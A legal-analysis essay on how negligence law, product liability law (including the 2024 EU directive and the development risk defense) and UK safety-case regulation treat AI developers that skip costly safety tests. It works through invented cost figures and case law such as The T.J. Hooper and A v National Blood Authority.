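In the invented case, each test would prevent $6 million in expected harm. A developer is therefore negligent if it skips Test A, which costs $4 million, but it may skip Test B, which costs $15 million.

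The result depends on evaluating each test separately. Together the tests cost $19 million and prevent $12 million of expected harm, so a developer could bundle them and argue that it didn't have to run either. A claimant could make the opposite mistake and compare Test B's $15 million cost with the whole $18 million of harm expected before any testing. A rough estimate of the size of the harm is enough, because Test A is required and Test B is not for any harm between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

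For catastrophic harms, the formula can require very expensive precautions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and lowers that chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. The comprehensive program costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so the developer should pay for it.

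Juries probably don't reason like this. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, asks jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Wisconsin's, which appears in CALI's textbook chapter *Negligence*, refers to an "unreasonable risk of injury or damage". Neither mentions a formula or the cost of precautions. According to Geistfeld's *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* (2025), the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky has criticized the formula as an account of negligence law, but even he accepts that the case against a precaution gets stronger as its cost rises. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to which arguments should count, but a developer can't be confident that a jury will excuse it for skipping Test B because 15 is more than 6.

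### Why the developer's wealth makes no difference

Because courts measure care by an objective standard, the formula gives the same answer for both developers, even though only the larger one could afford Test A.

The classic case is Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), which Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reprints. A man built a haystack near the edge of his land, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. He had insured his stock and said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and destroyed his neighbor's cottages. His lawyer argued that he had honestly done his best and should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a standard based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

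Menlove lacked judgment, but similar reasoning applies to defendants who lack money. A contributor to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, points out that under a subjective standard an unusually inept person would owe others less care, because taking care is harder for that person. A poor developer could make the same argument about testing, and its users would then have less protection than a rich developer's users, even though the model could hurt them just as badly.

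Geistfeld describes a firm rule that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's finances when deciding whether there was a breach. A federal rule of evidence similarly prevents claimants from using a defendant's insurance to prove negligence. Choi writes that the same standard would apply to every AI modeler, "from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert". The four people with the medicines chatbot can therefore argue that pharmacists' red-teaming was not worth $400,000, but they can't use the fact that they had only $150,000 as a defense.

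Courts make allowances for some physical disabilities. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in a passage reprinted by Open Casebook that the law does not hold a blind man liable for failing to see. But a blind person still has to take other precautions. In Smith v. Sneller (1942), a salesman who was nearly blind fell into a trench in a Philadelphia sidewalk, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania denied him compensation because he had used no cane, dog or companion. If courts treated poverty like blindness, a developer that couldn't afford testing would presumably still have to protect people in some cheaper way, such as by releasing its model to far fewer users.

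Even this comparison may be too generous to developers, because the salesman was a claimant who endangered only himself. Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, finds that courts generally take claimants' personal abilities into account but expect a fixed amount of care from defendants.

### When the whole industry tests too little

A developer may reply that it tested as much as its competitors did. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow off New Jersey. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) recounts the trial judge's finding that with working radio receivers the tugs would have heard weather warnings in time to take shelter. The tugs' owner had supplied no radios, and only one shipping line in the trade did so.

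Hand nevertheless held the owner responsible. In a passage included in Whitney's *Economics 319*, he observed that an adequate receiver cost little and gave great protection, and that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Courts still rely on that line. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page that tracks later citations, lists a 2000 case in which a New York federal court quoted it in a dispute over a trucker who ignored temperature instructions.

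The modern equivalent of the radio is a test that costs little and catches serious faults. The package of automated tests priced earlier at about $13,000 is a good candidate, and a court could find small developers negligent for skipping it even if they all did. This argument is weaker for expensive or experimental methods. Choi doesn't think a reasonable developer has to adopt cutting-edge research that isn't yet well established in practice, and many interpretability tools probably fall into that category.

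A developer takes a greater legal risk by falling below industry practice than by matching it. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. So if most developers start running a test, the rest will find it harder to argue that the test costs too much.

Choi suggests that AI developers might be better off under the standard that courts use for doctors and lawyers, who are negligent only if they depart from an established practice in their field. He argues that AI methods are changing quickly and that experts disagree about which are reasonable. Under this standard, courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would have to testify about what developers really do. However, an industry that tested too little could then set its own standard, which Hand refused to let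 the tug owners do.

### Small risks and the option of not releasing

English judges also weigh cost against risk, but they don't use a formula. In Bolton v. Stone (1951), a ball hit a woman on the road outside a cricket ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that the club was not negligent. Lord Reid thought that a careful person could ignore so small a risk, but that the difficulty of preventing it should not count. He added, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

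The cost of prevention mattered more in The Wagon Mound (No. 2), decided in 1966 by the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia. A ship had leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged two other ships. The risk of fire had been small, but the crew could have stopped the leak at no expense. Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person ignores even a small risk only for a good reason, such as the considerable cost of removing it.

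A developer that skips a $6,000 test for a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs is in much the same position as the ship's crew. Lord Reid's view in Bolton could also count against a developer that skips Test B. If a judge considered a 2% chance of a $600 million loss substantial, the test's $15 million price might not excuse skipping it.

The remark about not playing cricket suggests that stopping an activity can count as a precaution. The House of Lords considered this in Latimer v. AEC (1953). A storm had flooded a factory and left the floor slippery with oil. The owners put down sawdust but did not have enough for the whole floor, and a worker slipped on a bare patch. The judges decided that the danger was not serious enough for a careful employer to have closed the factory.

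For an AI developer, withholding the model is the equivalent of closing the factory. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can deal with this decision. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that courts look only at how carefully someone carries out an activity, not at whether they should have begun it. On this view, if nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behavior, there is no precaution a court can blame the developer for omitting.

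Ramakrishnan disagrees. He accepts that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. But he argues that social norms let people drive as they please, and that no similar norm lets companies release dangerous models. He also cites Lance v. Wyeth (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended its release by saying it could not reduce a serious danger. He found no AI developer that had tried this argument in court.

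Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument, at least where a danger is known and serious. Suppose a developer has run Test A and the model still carries $12 million of expected harm. A careful developer would hold the model back if releasing it would bring $10 million in benefits to the company, its users and everyone else, but could reasonably release it if the benefits were $100 million. Even if a court accepted the smaller developer's lack of money as a reason for skipping Test A, the developer would gain little, because it would still have to show that releasing the model untested was worth more than $18 million to society.

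### Defendants whose means do count

In some situations, courts do consider what a particular defendant can afford. In February 1961, lightning set fire to a tall tree on Allan Goldman's land in Western Australia. He had the tree cut down and could then have put the fire out with water, but he left it to burn itself out. Three days later the wind rose, the temperature reached 105°F, and the fire spread to his neighbors' properties.

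In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), the Privy Council measured Goldman's duty to control a fire by what was reasonable to expect "in his individual circumstances", because he had not started it. The judges thought it unjust to demand excessive spending from a person of modest means who had a hazard thrust upon him. Lawyers often call this a measured duty. Goldman still lost, because putting out the fire had been well within his powers.

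English courts adopted this approach in a case that the defendant also lost. The National Trust, a conservation charity, had an unstable mound of earth on its land and refused a neighbor's offer to pay half the cost of making it safe. A few weeks later there was a large fall of earth. e-lawresources' *Leakey & Ors v National Trust* quotes Lord Justice Megaw, who said that the duty depends on what "the particular man - not the average man" can do, and that his means count where removing the danger requires serious expenditure. *Leakey v The National Trust* lists other factors, including how difficult the work would be and whether there was time to do it.

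A developer doesn't fit this exception, because it made the model and chose to release it. Nor do the four people who adapted somebody else's model, since they chose to build on it. A better candidate would be a small website that lets users share models and discovers that a stranger has uploaded a dangerous one. The website's owner might have to take only the precautions it could afford, but removing the file would cost almost nothing.

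Courts also give some leeway to public bodies. According to commentary on the Privy Council decision, New Zealand councils may weigh cost and public benefit when dealing with landslips. *measuring a measured duty* (2010), a post on the housing-law blog Nearly Legal, starts from the Goldman test in discussing a dispute involving the council in Rochdale, England. In Marcic v. Thames Water (2003), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose home had repeatedly flooded because the sewers were too small. It left a regulator to decide which sewers the company should improve first.

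Thames Water was a private company, but it could not turn customers' sewage away, and the regulator limited its prices. Councils are in a similar position because they have to provide many services from a limited budget. An AI developer can usually raise more money, charge more or cancel a product. A public hospital that built its own model would have a tight budget, but it would rarely have to use the model before testing it.

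Geistfeld describes another way resources can matter. Before asking whether a defendant was careful, a court may have to decide whether people like the defendant owed a duty at all. To decide this, it considers the burden on an ordinary member of the group, but still not the individual defendant's wealth. A duty that would be reasonable in a wealthy community might be too heavy in a poor one.

A small developer could use this argument to ask for a lighter duty for everyone in its position. Much would depend on how the court defined that group. The typical member might have billions in revenue if the group consisted of all companies releasing models that can help people build weapons, or be a hobbyist if it consisted of everyone who adapts an open model. But a court also has to give equal weight to the people the duty protects, and a patient who takes the wrong dose is hurt just as badly when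 the chatbot comes from a small firm. Defining the group as "developers with less than $3 million" would also look like an attempt to get around the rule that excludes evidence of wealth.

Geistfeld points out that until the early twentieth century, many American states could imprison people who couldn't pay what they owed for an accident, which was a good reason to keep liability narrow. Bankruptcy is a lighter burden than prison, and insurance makes liability easier to bear, so courts now have less reason to narrow a small developer's duty.

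### Would the omitted test have made a difference?

A claimant who proves that a developer should have run a test must also show that the test would probably have revealed the fault, and that the developer would then have repaired the model or held it back.

Suppose a developer negligently skipped a test that had a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous fault, which the developer would certainly have fixed if it had known. Someone harmed by the fault would lose a negligence claim, because the test would more likely than not have missed it. Across 100 such cases, testing would have prevented about 40 of the harms, but no claimant would receive anything. If the chance of detection had been 60%, all 100 would receive full compensation. Claims are also weaker when the developer might not have fixed a fault it found. A 70% chance of finding the fault and a 70% chance of then fixing it give only a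 49% chance of preventing the harm, so the claim would fail.

Claimants can sometimes avoid this problem by naming a better test. AdvBench's 520 prompts have a 41% chance of catching a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, by the detection arithmetic given earlier. Using 693 varied prompts raises that chance to slightly over 50%. The additional prompts cost about $350, so a claimant could plausibly argue that a careful developer would have run them.

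This doesn't work in the invented case. Test A lowers the chance of harm from 3% to 2%, so it would have prevented only a third of the harms that occur without it. Both developers are negligent if they skip Test A, but neither has to pay. Tests A and B together would have prevented two thirds, but skipping Test B was not negligent, so the claimant can't rely on it. A developer that cared only about its legal bills would therefore save the $4 million.

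Proportional compensation would remove this incentive. If a court awarded a third of the loss, the larger developer could expect to pay $6 million for skipping Test A (3% of $200 million), equal to the expected harm the test would have prevented. Some American courts do something similar for patients whose doctors' mistakes deprived them of a chance of recovery. If courts instead awarded the whole loss whenever a developer had skipped a required test, the developer could expect to pay $18 million, three times the expected harm the test would have prevented.

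Weil sees the difficulty of proving causation as a reason to hold developers liable without proof of negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claimants. In Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers (1962), a sailor went overboard, and his captain did not turn back because nobody had seen the man for more than five hours. A search might well have failed, but the court still ordered full damages. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, even the claim in the Test A case could go to a jury.

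Courts have also made it easier to prove what someone would have done with better information. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many judges let a jury assume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. Judges could similarly let a jury assume that a developer would have acted on an alarming test result. To dispute this, the developer would have to argue that it would have released the model anyway, which would look bad to a jury.

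### Letting the malfunction count as evidence

An injured user often can't find out which tests a developer skipped or what they would have cost. Experts who could explain this may have worked for the large developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that courts adopt a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. The behavior would qualify if it resembled a serious crime or deliberate wrong by a human, or perhaps if it violated a clear expectation of safety. Courts already reason this way about some accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence.

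In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. To argue that the cost of a test was disproportionate, the developer would have to produce its own figures for what the test would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

The doctrine helps claimants prove breach but helps only indirectly with causation, since Ramakrishnan assumes the claimant can show that the model caused the injury. But juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, and he observes that courts are more lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. A claimant with only the malfunction as evidence of negligence might get less leniency than one with internal e-mails about canceled tests.

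Ramakrishnan considers the objection that claimants would have less reason to look for such e-mails, so the public would learn less about how developers work. He replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others, and that claimants would still have a reason to investigate because they might win punitive damages.

A more serious problem is that careful developers' models malfunction too. Suppose half of all developers run Test A and their models cause harm 2% of the time, while the other half skip it and their models cause harm 3% of the time. Then 60% of the harms come from developers that skipped the test, so a jury that knew only about the harm could do little better than guess whether the developer had skipped it. Ramakrishnan limits the doctrine to egregious behavior, where he thinks the inference of negligence is much stronger. That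 is plausible for a fault that a few hundred prompts would have revealed, but much less so for one that appears once in 100,000 conversations, even if the behavior is egregious.

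## Product liability: the knowledge that testing would have given the maker

Under product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless, which a negligence claim would require. A developer's reasons for skipping a test often still matter, because a court may have to decide whether anyone could have known about the defect, and that depends on what testing would have revealed.

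### Whether an AI model is a product

American courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that software usually did not count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal trial court in Florida considered the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let his mother's claims go ahead, treating the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

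That ruling came early in the case, and other courts don't have to follow it. Ramakrishnan lists similar decisions about other software. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a federal court in California held in 2023 that some design features of social media platforms were. But a California state court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims against them continue.

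The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product counts as the manufacturer of the modified product, as would the four people who turned an open model into a medicines chatbot.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Models on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A later update that substantially modifies such a model would probably bring it under the new rules.

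Some harms fall outside both systems. American product liability covers only products sold or distributed commercially. As Ramakrishnan points out, that leaves out a model stolen from its developer, or one that does damage while the developer is using it internally. The European directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, lost private data and damage to property not used exclusively for work. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI after the break-in, because Hugging Face is a company.

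Openly released weights are often outside the rules too. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model for free and a company builds it into a product, an injured user can sue the company but not the university. American law probably draws a similar line. Ramakrishnan thinks a release meant to increase demand for the developer's other products is arguably commercial, while a release without that motive almost certainly is not. He is wary of extending the rules to noncommercial releases, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects, which could include a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app.

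A company that adapts an open model also takes on faults that nobody tested for. Under the directive, a firm that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification did not affect. A garage that fits new brakes to a car can easily show that it never touched the airbags. Further training can change parameters throughout a model, so the medicines team would find it much harder to prove that a dangerous behavior came entirely from the original model.

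### Where the price of a safer design counts

If one bottle in a batch has a crack, American law makes the manufacturer pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the manufacturer was. Copies of an AI model are identical, so if one copy gives lethal advice, the fault is normally in the design. The Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that many American courts follow, has a different rule for designs. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe.

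Suppose the medicines chatbot recommends doses without asking about kidney disease, and a patient with kidney disease takes too much. A safer version would ask first. The patient has a strong case if that version would have cost another $20,000 and prevented $1 million in expected harm, but a weak one if it would have cost another $5 million or made the chatbot useless to most patients.

Cost therefore matters much as it does in the Hand formula, and Ramakrishnan considers this test quite close to negligence. How much money the developer has still makes no difference, because the court is comparing designs.

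Some states apply a consumer-expectation test instead or as well, and consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The price of a safer design is not directly a factor in this test. The test is easy to apply to a chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, but hard to apply to an agent that works alone for days, because few consumers have a settled idea of how safe such an agent should be. Izquierdo Grau reports in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that some scholars would rather compare designs, since people's expectations of AI may be illusory.

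In California, a claimant can also win by showing that a design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks (Barker v. Lull Engineering, 1978). The state's supreme court put this burden on makers because it reasoned that they have most of the technical evidence. A Californian developer that argues a safer design was too expensive therefore has to produce the figures.

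### What the maker should have known

Because a comparison of designs covers only foreseeable risks, a developer may argue that it did not know about the fault. Borel v. Fibreboard (1973) limits that argument. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas for more than thirty years, and the dust gave him two diseases, one a fatal cancer. The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to workers like him.

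The federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field. They had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products, and the more dangerous a product might be, the more research they had to do. The Third Restatement has a similar rule, which treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, known in law as constructive knowledge.

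The rule is hard on a developer that could not pay for a worthwhile test. A court could easily decide that reasonable testing of the medicines chatbot included red-teaming by pharmacists. The law would then treat the four people who made it as if they knew what the pharmacists would have found, even though they could not have paid for that testing. However, the rule does not treat a developer as knowing what it could have learned only through an unreasonably expensive search.

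In Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982), another asbestos case, New Jersey's supreme court went further and refused to let manufacturers argue that nobody could have known of the danger. It reasoned that what an industry knows depends partly on how much it spends on safety research, so makers should have a reason to spend more. Two years later, in Feldman v. Lederle, the court limited Beshada to its circumstances, but it required a maker that claims ignorance to prove that the information was unavailable.

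The reasoning in Beshada applies well to AI. Whether anyone can detect a hidden objective in a model depends largely on how much the biggest developers have invested in interpretability. If those developers could always argue that detection was technically infeasible, they would benefit legally from having invested little.

Many courts refuse to treat a failure to test as a wrong in its own right. A California appeals court did so in Valentine v. Baxter (1999), a case about breast implants. A claimant who can't say what a test would have shown can't connect its absence to an injury. The claimant has to sue over the design or a missing warning, and can then use the skipped test to show what the maker should have known. A developer that tested almost nothing therefore owes no compensation if its model happens to be harmless.

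Constructive knowledge also gives companies less reason to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan explains that companies often have legal reasons not to test, because a bad result can help claimants prove that the product caused their injuries, and can expose the company to punitive damages if it shows the company knew of the danger. He thinks a general rule of liability without fault would strengthen the incentive to avoid evidence about causation. Under the constructive-knowledge rule, a developer that ought to have known of a danger pays compensation whether or not it tested, though it may still avoid punitive damages by not testing.

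### Knowledge that anyone could have had

In 1957 a German company began selling thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for nausea in pregnancy. About 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. Izquierdo Grau traces Europe's rules on undiscovered dangers to this disaster. In 1976 the European Commission proposed making manufacturers pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Critics warned that insuring against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and might discourage innovation.

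The 1985 directive was a compromise. An injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product entered circulation. This is the development risk defense, and member states could exclude it.

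British law worded the defense differently, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned the rule back into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the leading authority on the defense, partly because the Commission could not point to any British court that had read the statute this way.

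But they also set a much stricter standard than negligence law does. Industry practice is irrelevant, and so is what the producer knew. The producer has to show that even the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect.

The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, gave an example of inaccessible knowledge in which a researcher in Manchuria discovers a defect and publishes the finding in Chinese in a local journal. The Advocate General thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about it, but considered a risk foreseeable if even one scientist had raised it in the literature that the scientific community shares. Izquierdo Grau notes that machine translation and AI have since made it harder for manufacturers to claim ignorance.

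The judge in the English case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001) suggested that a better example of inaccessible knowledge would be unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory. Suppose a leading AI developer has a secret tool for detecting hidden objectives. Its competitors could say that they had no access to this knowledge, but the developer could hardly say the same.

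### When only an expensive search would find the fault

A method for finding a fault may be well known but very expensive. The wording of the defense contains no exception for cost, but courts have disagreed about what a manufacturer must have been unable to discover.

The English case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could detect the virus. The blood authorities argued that the defense protected them because they could not have discovered which bags were infected. Mr Justice Burton rejected this, holding that once people know of a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product is liable for the resulting harm, even if the law obliges it to supply.

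Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar conclusion in 1995, after a mineral-water bottle exploded because of a tiny crack that no inspection could have revealed. The danger of refilled bottles of fizzy drinks was already well known, so the defense did not apply.

Two other courts asked whether the producer could have found the defect in the particular item. In 1999 an Amsterdam court heard the case of a patient who received HIV-infected blood from a donor who had given it too soon after infection for the usual tests to detect the virus. A more sensitive test was in development, but the judges accepted that it could not practically be used for screening and allowed the defense. In 2000 an Australian court excused a supplier whose oysters carried hepatitis A, although people knew that oysters could carry it. Burton found neither decision persuasive. The Australian statute had different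 wording, and it was unclear whether anyone had argued before the Dutch court that a known risk rules out the defense.

Whether the defense protects an AI developer depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. If the risk is that language models sometimes give dangerous advice, the defense almost never applies, because everyone knows that they do. The defense is more likely to apply if the court describes the risk narrowly, for example as one model recommending a fatal combination of two medicines only when the user writes in Portuguese, because perhaps nobody could have known about that before the first accident.

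Most of the scholars Izquierdo Grau cites on this question take the broad view, arguing that unpredictability is inherent in AI and that its producers must accept the risk. The new directive partly supports them, because its preamble holds a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. Yet the same legislators kept the defense for software, and no developer could use it if a court described the risk broadly enough.

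Even on the narrow view, testers could discover most faults with unlimited money. By the arithmetic given earlier, they would need about 300 million prompts to be 95% sure of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 million conversations. At $2 each, that would cost $600 million. On a literal reading of the directive, this fault is discoverable, since everyone knows how to run prompts. The Amsterdam decision supports a more lenient reading, under which a fault isn't discoverable if finding it would take a search that nobody could carry out in practice.

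The literal reading seems closer to the approach of the European Court of Justice. Its Advocate General expected producers to deal with foreseeable risks by spending more on research or buying insurance. The defense seems to have helped few companies. Calderini and Cantamessa, in *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, found very few reported examples and said the defense is usually interpreted so narrowly that it has little practical value to producers. A developer that lacked the money for a known test has an even weaker case, because the standard is objective.

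Cost can also come up earlier, when a European court decides whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public was entitled to expect. The Queen's Bench Division excluded the cost and difficulty of precautions from this decision, because investigating them would in effect bring back negligence.

Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues, in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, compare thirteen European legal systems and describe a long debate over whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. In Wilkes v. DePuy (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another English judge disagreed with Burton and thought that the ease of avoiding a risk could sometimes matter.

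### How the new directive changes a dispute over testing

Under the 2024 directive, claimants must still prove the defect, but doing so is much easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court can require the developer to compile that evidence into new, understandable documents. If the developer refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective.

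A developer that relies on the development risk defense has to prove it, so a court might well ask for its test plans and any proposals it rejected. But the developer can't disclose the results of tests it never ran, so the duty to disclose doesn't give it another reason to run them.

A court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. It presumes causation if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. This could help claimants who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works.

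These presumptions resemble the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. The developer can rebut them, but proof that it took reasonable care is not enough.

Under the old directive, the defense depended on the state of knowledge when the product went into circulation. Under the new one, it also depends on the state of knowledge while the manufacturer controls the product. This affects hosted models, because a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. For example, a developer might release a model in January with a fault that nobody could have found at the time. If somebody publishes an audit method in June that would reveal the fault, and the model injures a user in September, the developer may have lost the defense.

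The wording is ambiguous because it joins the moment of release and the period of control with "or". A developer could argue that the fault only needs to have been undiscoverable at release. But the preamble's explanation of the defense mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the European Parliament and Council expected manufacturers to keep looking for faults after release.

Member states can still exclude the defense. *The Economic and Legal Bases of the Development Risk Defence* lists only Finland and Luxembourg as having done so under the old directive, and Izquierdo Grau adds narrower exclusions, such as Spain's for medicines and food. States may keep these exclusions. A new one must cover specific product categories, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state may have to wait six months while the Commission considers it. A country could therefore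 make the developers of medical chatbots, for example, pay for harm caused even by faults that nobody could have discovered.

The directive makes one concession to small companies. If a small firm's software becomes part of a larger firm's product, the larger firm can agree not to recover compensation from the small firm. Injured people can still sue either company. If the liable company is insolvent, a member state may compensate the victims through a fund, preferably without using public money.

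### A fault that only Test B would have revealed

Suppose in the invented case a developer ran Test A, skipped Test B and released the model. A fault that only Test B would have revealed then caused the $600 million harm. A negligence claim based on the skipped test would fail, because Test B would have cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

An American design-defect claim would probably fail too, but for a different reason. Suppose $14 million of Test B's $15 million price goes to finding the fault and $1 million to repairing it. The repaired model looks like a reasonable alternative design, because it costs only $1 million more and prevents $6 million of expected harm. The case then depends on whether the developer should have known of the fault, and reasonable testing would not have included a $14 million search.

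The claimant could reply that the developer knew the model still carried a 2% risk of serious harm, even if it didn't know where the harm would come from. Under a pure consumer-expectation test, neither the $14 million nor the $1 million would matter, and the claimant could win.

In Europe the claimants would probably win, at least for the kinds of damage the directive covers. Under Burton's approach, the cost of the search is irrelevant to whether the model was defective, and the existence of Test B shows that the fault was discoverable. Even the more lenient Dutch approach would not help the maker much, because companies do carry out $15 million searches.

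This liability would give the larger developer a reason to run Test A, which costs $4 million and would save it $6 million in expected compensation if it had to compensate everyone in full. The ordinary rules of negligence gave it no such reason, because claimants could not prove causation. The developer would still have no financial reason to run Test B, which would also save it $6 million but costs $15 million. It would expect to spend less by skipping that test and paying for any harm, as the owners of the steamship Reynolds had to pay for the dock.

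The smaller developer has no such reason. It is legally liable for the same compensation but can't lose more than its $3 million in assets. A 3% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $90,000, which Test A would reduce by only $30,000.

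## Safety cases: proving that further testing would cost far too much

A developer with only $3 million has little to fear from a lawsuit over a $600 million harm, so a regulator that wants to influence it has to act before release. British regulators already do this in several dangerous industries. Operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants have to show in a safety case that their facilities are safe enough. They can leave out a safety measure because of its cost only if they show that the cost is far out of proportion to the benefit.

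### Why operators make the argument themselves

On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had taken a safety valve off it for maintenance. At the time, government inspectors checked platforms mainly against detailed rules. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to work out for themselves how a disaster could happen on their platforms. In 1990 he recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992.

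Other industries have done something similar. Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Major chemical sites have had to write safety reports since the 1980s, following an explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in England and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. According to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, anyone who wants to launch rockets from Britain now also has to include a safety case in the license application.

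A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "a gas leak will not kill the crew". The operator divides this into narrower claims, for example that detectors will notice a leak, that valves will then shut, and that the walls of the crew's quarters will withstand a fire. Each narrow claim needs evidence, such as test records. If the records for the walls are missing, the argument is incomplete, even if the walls are strong enough.

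### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

British safety law usually requires an operator to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this standard ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Its meaning comes from Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), in which a miner's widow sued after the side of an underground road fell and killed him.

Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". In a passage quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, he told mine owners to weigh the risk against the sacrifice a precaution would require, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner may leave out the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

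A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. Under the Hand formula, a developer may stop testing once the next test costs more than the harm it would prevent, but under ALARP it must continue until the cost far exceeds that harm. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

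Asquith also required the owner to do this weighing before the accident, in a line quoted in Bampton's (2025) lecture on ALARP. This rule matters for feasibility claims because a developer sued over a skipped test has a strong incentive to hire an economist who will conclude that the test wasn't worth the money. A calculation made before the release is much better evidence that the developer skipped the test because of its cost.

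### The burden of proof

In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every part of the offense. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, however, the accused must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". They need only show that this is more likely than not. Albion Chambers' *Regulatory Newsletter* (2010) calls this reverse burden unusual in criminal law and reminds defendants that they could go to prison.

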